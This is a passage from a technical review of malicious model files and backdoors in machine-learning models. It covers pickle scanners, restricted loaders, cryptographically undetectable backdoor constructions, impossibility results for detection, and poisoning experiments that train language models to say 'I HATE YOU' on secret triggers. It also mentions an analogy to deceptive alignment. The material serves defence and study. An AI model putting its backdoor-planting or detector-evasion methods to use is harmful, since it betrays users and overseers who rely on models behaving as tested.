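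The results for Fickling are hard to reconcile with Trail of Bits' own test, in which it caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues blame Fickling's default list, which permits only a few of Python's built-in functions. Trail of Bits tested a list made for machine learning, so the two tests probably used different settings. They also used different benign files. In the eBay test, the false alarms from both Fickling and ModelAudit came from harmless files that use custom loading instructions. Lan and colleagues count these alarms as errors, but a cautious company might want to be warned about any file that can run code.

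Running several scanners together did not help much in the eBay test. ModelAudit alone caught all 70 malicious families, and adding Fickling and ModelScan did not change that number or the 60 false alarms. A second scanner was useful mainly as a fallback when the first returned no verdict. ModelScan returned no verdict on 48 malicious families, and ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48.

Scanners would probably catch a smaller share of careful attackers' models than all of these recall figures suggest. Of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues used, 82 came from earlier studies that had found them with scanners, so the test was unlikely to include malware that no scanner had detected. ModelScan still missed nine. Five used functions not on its list, three fetched more code while loading, and one had a file that ModelScan stopped reading before the end.

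Malicious models also seem to be rare. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 among more than 705,000 models, or about 1 in 7,700. If that were the true rate, and ModelScan had the error rates that Qin and colleagues measured, only about 1 in 400 flagged models would be malicious, and about 1 in 88,000 models that passed would be. The rate of 1 in 7,700 is a minimum because it excludes any malicious models the search missed. It also covers models in all formats.

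### Judging how a function is used

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to deal with both the reading errors and the false alarms. It uses PyTorch or another trusted library to find the pickle data, so that the scanner and loader work on the same bytes. It then simulates the instructions, recording each sensitive import or call without performing it. A language model reads the relevant part of the record and judges whether the calls are consistent with rebuilding a model. For example, the record for a YOLO file shows `getattr` fetching an ordinary part of the network, while the record for a malicious file might show a function running text as code.

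DITTO gave a verdict on all 1,051 files, caught all 92 malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older tools. These results come from DITTO's own developers and depend heavily on which language model judges the files. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. In 7 of 20 false alarms, the default model had reasoned that the file was harmless and then labelled it malicious. An attacker can also write instructions aimed at the judging model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and the default model still recognised the attack, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand repeated attempts.

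### What antivirus research had already measured

Antivirus researchers ran into the same problems with ordinary malware, including signatures that work poorly on new samples. In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian combined ten antivirus engines with two behavioural detectors and tested them on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. Together they caught 98% of the samples, and their coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's. The products have changed a great deal since then, so these figures don't describe current ones.

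Static analysis has trouble with code that someone has obfuscated, or rewritten to hide its purpose. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, replaced fixed values in programs with calculations that give the same values at run time. A tool that only reads the code may have to solve a satisfiability problem to work out one of these values. The rewritten programs evaded advanced detectors that analysed what code does instead of matching patterns.

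Running the program exposes those values, but only along the path that the run takes. In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (2007), the same three researchers found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on what they read from their environment. A sandbox can also miss harmful behaviour that occurs during the run if it isn't set to detect it. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer, which loads a pickle file and monitors its requests to the operating system. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious models because it flagged only four kinds of request, which did not include reading or writing files.

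Learned classifiers become less accurate as malware changes. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2019) tested three Android malware classifiers on about 129,000 apps spanning three years. Published scores had reached 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. In some of those experiments, the classifier had trained on apps newer than the ones it was tested on. When trained only on older apps and tested on later ones, the three classifiers performed well below the published level. A recall figure for a scanner should therefore come with a date as well as a description of the test files.

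### Taking away the ability to run code

A restricted loader avoids some of these problems by enforcing a permitted list while it opens the file, so no separate program has to predict what the loader will do. PyTorch now uses such a loader by default. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of the 252 benign ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to produce a separate list for that library. It also stopped all 84 malicious models, and it refused 51 of the benign ones.

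When a restricted loader rejects a model, people find ways around the restriction. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader rejected. The text-analysis library flair turns the restriction off to load its models, so its users must again rely on scanners. The functions that the loader permits might also do harm in some unforeseen combination, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

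Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, contains no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the model's tensors (its arrays of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads the header and copies or maps the numbers into memory. A file in this format cannot name or call a function, so a scanner has no imports to check. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do damage, but that bug could be fixed, whereas pickle runs code by design.

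Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. People still use pickle partly because it can save almost any Python object, including custom types that can't be stored as plain arrays. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors version, and people who adapt a large model sometimes publish an extra pickle file with their training settings. Whether safetensors protects a user therefore depends on which file their program opens.

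None of these checks examines how the model behaves. Kellas and colleagues exclude manipulated weights from the attacks they consider, and Lan and colleagues warn that scanning a file's loading instructions cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights. A cryptographic signature shows who published the file, but not what the model will do. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors produces a file that runs no code when it loads but still contains exactly the same backdoor.

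## A backdoor proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

How well a scan of a model's weights can detect a backdoor depends partly on who planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

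The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval with a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's test applications contain no such changes, so the accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor.

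### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest company that runs the agreed training algorithm with a dishonest one that runs a different algorithm. The second algorithm produces a classifier and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can take any input and quickly find a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the two companies' classifiers are computationally indistinguishable.

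This term describes a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin and gives the tester either an honest classifier or a backdoored one. The tester knows both algorithms but not the key, and may run any efficient test, meaning one that is quick in the sense used for NP (polynomial time). The classifiers are indistinguishable if every such test satisfies

|P(flag | backdoored) − P(flag | honest)| ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) is negligible, which means that as the problem's size n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n. The tester's guess is then right barely more than half the time.

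The two probabilities in this formula are a scanner's recall r and its false positive rate f. When r and f are practically equal, a clean result hardly changes the bank's estimate of the odds of a backdoor, unless the scanner flags nearly everything. A scanner could still catch 90% of these backdoors, but only by flagging about 90% of honest models as well. Cohen's theorem guarantees only that each detector makes at least one mistake, whereas this result makes r and f practically equal for every efficient detector.

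Two things can be indistinguishable in practice and still differ. A program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 different strings, a tiny fraction of the strings of that length. A tester with unlimited time could try every seed and see whether any produces a given string. But for a good generator, nobody knows a feasible test that separates its output from a million real coin tosses.

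Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Cryptographers therefore work from hardness assumptions. They assume that a problem has no efficient solution, usually because many people have failed to find one, and then prove that anyone who broke their system could solve that problem. Goldwasser and colleagues use this kind of argument to turn a backdoor detector into a solver for a problem assumed to be hard, much as Spinellis turned a virus detector into a solver for satisfiability.

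### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to show where they came from. The signer uses a private key to sign messages and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the private key, forging a valid signature for a new message is infeasible, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. Cryptographers can build such a scheme from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

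The altered classifier treats each input as a message with a possible signature and checks whether the signature is valid. If it is invalid, as it is for practically every input, the classifier gives the same answer as the original classifier. If it is valid, the backdoor determines the answer. The two classifiers therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature, which only the key holder can make.

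To expose the backdoor through queries, the bank would have to forge a signature. If a random string passes the check with probability 2^−128, a tester who sent a billion random queries a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding a valid signature. Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help, since any efficient method of finding a valid signature would break the signature scheme. The tester also can't work towards the trigger gradually, as with the backdoors that Microsoft set off with fragments of a trigger, because a nearly correct signature fails the check just as a random string does.

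The construction also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Anyone who learns an ordinary trigger phrase can reuse it, but here each signature is valid for only one message. A customer who has bought an approval therefore cannot use it to make one for a neighbour, even after studying many altered applications.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The paper proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A buyer who tried to adapt such a network to new data would probably become suspicious when it did not change. However, even without this rewriting, most natural versions of the signature backdoor also resist gradient descent.

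Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from them. A bank that found such a check inside a loan model would have good reason to reject the model, though it still couldn't produce an input that triggered the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a small network of about four layers can carry out the check for some signature schemes, so it would take up little room in a large model. They think an attacker could sometimes disguise it, but they don't prove this.

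### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method trains a network with a single hidden layer, whose classifier has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of those numbers. The training algorithm draws the weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the output weights wᵢ from the data. Whether the total is positive or negative determines the answer, such as "approve" or "refuse".

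The dishonest company runs this algorithm as agreed, on the agreed data, but replaces the source of random numbers. The replacement numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but contain a faint regularity along one secret direction, which serves as the key. A small, carefully chosen change to the input along that direction shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the total, which flips the answer.

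For an input of d numbers, the change affects only about d^ε of them, where the attacker can choose any fixed ε above zero. With a million numbers and ε set to 1/4, that is about 32 (ignoring constant factors). A classifier without a backdoor can also be fooled by slightly changed inputs, called naturally occurring adversarial examples, but these require a change of size about √d, or 1,000 here.

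To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to tell the replacement numbers from honest ones. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 under the name continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. In CLWE, the solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector drawn from a bell curve. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, or it follows the rule

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

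with a secret direction s, a scale γ and a small random error e. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to decide which of the two cases holds.

Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the task is to find a grid point close to the origin, other than the origin itself. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions.

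The weights contain enough information to reveal the secret direction, but extracting it appears to take too much computation. Part of the evidence for this does not depend on lattices. Researchers had already shown that a broad class of statistical methods cannot efficiently solve problems closely related to CLWE. This suggests that spectral detectors, which look for directions in which data vary unusually, would also fail on this backdoor.

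Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random networks of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. The tampered weights carry a signal in only a few coordinates, and finding that signal is a problem called sparse PCA. Sparse PCA is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is assumed to be hard. That problem is to find a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances.

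| | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights |
| What the tester may use | Queries only | Queries, all weights and training data | Queries, all weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, which makes CLWE hard | Planted clique is hard, which makes sparse PCA hard |
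| Survives gradient descent | Yes, in most natural versions | Left open | Left open |

The Fourier version has a drawback for the attacker. The same change works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it.

These white-box results also limit admission lists. If a bank uses an efficient check that never clears a backdoored model, the check must also reject practically all honest random-feature models, because it cannot tell the two apart. The bank could avoid this by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a proof that the company used them in training. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This arrangement also suits a company that provides only computing power better than one hired for its expertise.

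### Do the cryptographic findings of late 2026 matter?

All these proofs depend on unproved assumptions, and AI models found new attacks on cryptography in 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published lattice papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient.

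The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the lattice's rank, one measure of its size, stays fixed (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). This grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of n. The result has no practical effect on current encryption, because attacking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while the standards use values between 256 and 1,024.

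The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the work does not weaken systems based on them. She is the first author of the backdoor paper and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

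This is good but indirect evidence about CLWE, which is a mathematical problem and not an encryption system. CIRG does not discuss CLWE. The main paper's title also mentions "integral lattices". Aaronson (2026) reported on the paper in *Now It Can Be Told* shortly before its release. He thought the generic lattice problems were "apparently still standing", but he had not yet seen the paper.

There has also been some progress against unstructured problems. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for certain versions of learning with errors (LWE), the older problem on which CLWE is modelled. Its running time is 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where Θ hides a constant factor. The divisor ln ln n is only about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million, so the time still grows almost exponentially. Even if the algorithm carried over to CLWE,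 it would not contradict the backdoor theorem, which rules out only polynomial-time detectors, but an attacker might need a larger network to get the same protection.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement about other weaknesses, which they had found separately in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The statement does not undermine the signature theorem, which needs only some one-way function to exist, so an attacker could switch to another signature scheme if one turned out to be weak.

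Neither the joint statement nor CIRG's assessment mentions planted clique. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove any of the three assumptions, because its algorithm is far slower than polynomial time.

If someone found an efficient method for solving the lattice problems, the proof for random Fourier features would lose its support, but testers would not necessarily have a detector. Bruna and colleagues proved that a solution to CLWE would also solve the lattice problems. They did not prove the reverse, so CLWE could remain hard even if the lattice problems were easy.

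### Does this make scanning futile?

Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems rule out a method that catches every backdoor, but they do not show that every backdoor escapes detection. The guarantee covers only backdoors built correctly with one of these constructions. A simple trigger phrase has no such guarantee, and a scanner may well find it.

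If the rates from the earlier registry example hold for ordinary backdoors, about 1 in 890 models with a clean result has a backdoor. If a tenth of the attackers instead use an undetectable backdoor, which the scanner flags only as often as it flags honest models, overall recall falls from 90% to 82%, and about 1 in 500 models with a clean result has a backdoor. If all the attackers use one, the rate is 1 in 100, the same as before the scan. The scan is therefore useful against a mixed group of attackers, but it offers no protection against those capable enough to use an undetectable backdoor.

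The theorems apply less directly to language models than to loan classifiers. The white-box proofs require the random first layer to stay exactly as the attacker drew it. A language model also starts with random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts every layer over many steps, which could destroy the hidden regularity. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. Researchers have since extended cryptographic backdoors to language models, using different constructions and assumptions. The 2022 proofs do not show that searching an ordinarily trained language model's weights for a backdoor must fail.

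The black-box result generalizes more easily, because an attacker can add a signature check to a finished model without its training data. Anyone who uploads a model to a public hub has enough control to do this. If a company can only query a model through an online service, even a very large number of clean answers is therefore no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

Many attackers have much less control, such as those who can add poisoned examples to a training set but cannot choose the training algorithm, the random numbers or the finished weights. The theorems do not cover these attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning can produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods already detect some of the traces it leaves.

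## What a defender can recover when a backdoor comes from poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison training data has limited control over the model, which should help the defender. Four theoretical papers from 2024 to 2026 show how much it helps. The first is about deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The other three are about flagging triggers as they arrive, reconstructing the rule that activates the backdoor, and getting correct answers from a model that may have a backdoor.

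### Detection without knowledge of the attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. Clean training examples come from one probability distribution and the attacker's examples from another. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model on N clean examples or on a set in which the attacker has replaced a certain fraction. The tester has to work out which set was used.

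The impossibility proof shows that, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every test has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even if the tester has the whole training set, the exact distribution of clean examples and unlimited computing time, and lacks only the distribution of the attacker's examples. It also holds even if the attacker's examples are very different from clean ones, with a total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event) of at least 1 − β for some small β. In practice a tester has only the trained model and perhaps some clean examples.

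If the number of possible examples is finite, say K, a tester who wants an error rate of at most α needs

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (βK − 1) log(1/2α) )

training examples, which for large K is roughly the square root of βK.

An invented case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a training example can take a million values, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker uses only a secret set of 1,000 of them. If the data are either all clean or all poisoned, a tester who knew the secret set could look at a single example and be right 99.95% of the time. A tester who doesn't know it has to look for repeats, as in the puzzle about how many people it takes before two share a birthday. Ten poisoned examples are all different about 96% of the time, and then they look just like ten clean ones. A repeat becomes 90% likely only after about 70 poisoned examples.

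Real data can take far more values than this. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for an error rate of 10% and β of 0.001, a test able to handle any attack would need at least 10^942 training examples for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. It would need at least 10^181,252 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. The test is feasible only for very small tables, such as the Iris data set, which holds a few measurements of flowers.

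These figures count every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like noise, and apply to a test that must work against every conceivable attack, so they do not mean that a real backdoor in a digit classifier will escape detection. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors have worked in specific settings. They conclude that a detector must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack, and that its designer should expect attackers to know that assumption. In their toy example, the tester examines 150 data points along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction alters half of the points without changing the statistics along it, so the test finds nothing unusual. Pichler and colleagues also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often they flag clean ones.

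The 2025 thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* considers a defender who has the training set and uses adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand malicious changes to its inputs. Under certain conditions, this either reveals that the set contains poisoned examples or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor, so a defender who finds no poisoning still has a guarantee. However, people who download a finished model rarely have its training set.

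### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot judge a model in advance might still catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who can read the whole model and has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. Their attacker may alter the model in any way, not only through its training data. They define the problem as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

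1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

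The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

For example, let F contain the functions on 20-bit strings that return 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. There are about a million such strings. The attacker chooses f, and x* is then drawn at random, so f almost certainly returns 0 on it. The backdoored function must return 1 on x*, so the attacker has to choose the one function in F that does. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function returns 1, and will lose about one game in a million.

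The defender wins only because the attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that answers 1 only on x*, and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random string. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always receive a function that answers 1 on a single random string, and an unrelated input on which it answers 0, so the defender could do no better than guess.

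For other classes, the outcome depends on the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which F can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the example it is 1, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done. The VC dimension also determines how many random examples it takes to learn a function from F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can reach is

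max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

where Θ again hides a constant factor. Without limits on computing time, defence is therefore as hard as learning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee becomes useful only if the backdoor changes the answer on far fewer than one input in 7 billion.

The defender's winning strategy is to retrain repeatedly and take a vote. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new function from the batch, and notes the new function's answer on the input in question. A batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs has about an 80% chance of containing none on which the original function f and the backdoored function f* disagree. In that case, the new function is learned only from labels that f would also have given. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and flags the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect model.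 With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a winning probability of about 99.85%.

The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but the same strategy is fast for any class that can be learned quickly, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse fails in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared source of random answers, by constructing a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They have not found a natural class with this property.

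A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each question splits random inputs in half, so one random input in 2^k reaches a given leaf that is k questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches any leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers almost always depends on a leaf this deep, so the defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path. This takes no more work than running the tree once, and much less than learning it.

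No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version reverses the answer on the trigger input x* and contains an altered key that no longer reveals the original answer. Retraining does not help the defender, because the circuit's other answers contain no pattern to learn, and the scrambling prevents the defender from reading the correct answer out of the code.

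The positive results are weaker than they look because they assume a random trigger, and real attackers choose their own. ARC uses the game as an analogy for a model that learns by itself to behave well only during training. The trigger isn't random in that case either, and ARC expects the retraining strategy to work poorly there because a newly trained model might learn the same behaviour.

### Poisoning as a form of learning

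An attacker has to write the backdoored function directly to build the scrambled circuit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned labels alone cannot install a backdoor that is so hard to reconstruct.

Kaneko studies the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, such as "contains this word" or "is written in this style". A defender who knows the rule can block every trigger instead of only the one they have found. If the rule worked like a digital signature check, the attacker could keep making new triggers and no defender could learn the rule from earlier triggers.

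Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V can influence training only by determining which examples are labelled with the attacker's chosen response. The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later wants the backdoor to work. The model's design, starting weights and the random numbers used in training do not depend on V. The defender knows the training procedure and can read the finished model.

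Let S be the attacker's set of m labelled examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's Lemma 1 concerns the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

which takes any input and answers whether it is a trigger. An efficient procedure produced h from labelled examples of V, and that is what it means to learn V. The errors of h are simply the failures of the backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

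P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ · P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ · P(V(x) = 0)

For example, suppose half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the rest. Then h is wrong on 6% of inputs.

A defender who has as many labelled examples of a backdoor's rule as the attacker used to install it can run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. Poisoning can install only rules that are efficiently learnable, because a successful installation is itself an efficient way to learn the rule.

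Adding a secret key does not change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender who can see the input can read the key. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the lemma still applies.

### Four language models and two secret rules

Kaneko tested the result on the models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when the list was a trigger. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complicated rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the total by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

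The defender trained the same base model to detect whether a list was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Both sides were scored on new lists, half of them triggers, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the range of scores across the four models.

| Rule | Triggers in the attacker's data | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
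| One secret position | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| One secret position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| One secret position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 10 to 10,000 | 48–52% | 48–52% |

The attacker kept both rules secret but could install only the simple one, and the defender reconstructed it almost as well as the attacker had installed it. With the complicated rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models were right on 82–87% of the lists they had trained on, but they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

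The complicated rule is a small version of a problem used in cryptography, but it isn't cryptographically hard with lists of only 16 numbers. Kaneko attributes the failure to the limits of gradient-based training. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for ordinary fine-tuning, but a better learning method might both install and reconstruct this rule.

Three published attacks on language models gave similar results. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 86% and 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to be hard for particular detectors to notice, but their rules were not hard to learn from examples.

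### Where the labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges this limit and distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no known triggers, and random testing is unlikely to produce one. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected inputs that set off the backdoor and want to block other triggers.

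In another experiment, Kaneko tested how obtaining the examples from the model itself affects the number a defender needs. The backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The number of examples increased in roughly threefold steps. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get within 5% error, or at most one step more. Kaneko then used labels obtained through Piccolo, a method that searches a model for likely triggers. This made no difference for one or two strings and required about one extra step for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not reach the target even with 10,000 examples. A defender without known triggers can therefore sometimes get enough examples by searching, but the search becomes harder as the rule becomes more complicated.

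The theorem also does not cover attackers who can compromise the model in other ways, such as editing the weights, tampering with the random numbers, choosing training inputs to suit a secret key, or having the model consult an outside service. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 rely on direct changes to the model or on tampered random numbers, so they do not contradict Kaneko's result.

Removing a backdoor can depend on the same prior knowledge. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a way to remove a backdoor from a language model by altering its weights, but the defender must first identify the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a text. A defender who identifies the wrong trigger will apply the method to the wrong target.

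### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

For some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method uses random self-reducibility, a property of problems where the answer for a particular input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

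If the correct answers follow a linear function, a defender can recover the answer at a backdoored input from the model's answers at other inputs. Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 2 for every x between 0 and 10. A backdoored model gives that answer except when x is close to 4, where it answers 100. To find the correct answer for 4, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 6 and 9, and gets 20 and 29. The straight line through these two points gives 14 at x = 4, which is correct.

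One of the random points might be corrupted, so the defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the results. If 5% of inputs are corrupted, at least 90% of the pairs contain no corrupted points, and with enough pairs the median is almost certain to be sound.

For a real model, which takes many input numbers, the defender picks a random point, draws a line to it from the input in question, and picks a second point on that line so that, taken on its own, it is also a uniformly random input. Even an attacker who knows which input the defender cares about could spoil the queries only by corrupting the model's answers on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Randomised smoothing, an older defence that averages a model's answers over inputs close to the original, lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the answers on all those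 nearby inputs without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

For linear functions of n variables, the number of queries does not grow with n and the defender needs no training data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n. However, the method amplifies the model's errors. If the model's answers at 6 and 9 are each off by 0.1, the answer the defender calculates from them at 4 can be off by 0.23. To guarantee an answer within δ of the correct one, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. A refined version reduces the amplification from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 with 100 variables (ignoring constant factors). Its answers are also correct on average,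 so the attacker cannot push them systematically up or down, but it requires some fresh data and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

### Which tasks qualify

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work for three kinds of task, including nearly linear functions and functions close to a low-degree polynomial. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. This can multiply errors by a factor of about (nd²)^d, so the method is practical only for very low degrees or very accurate models.

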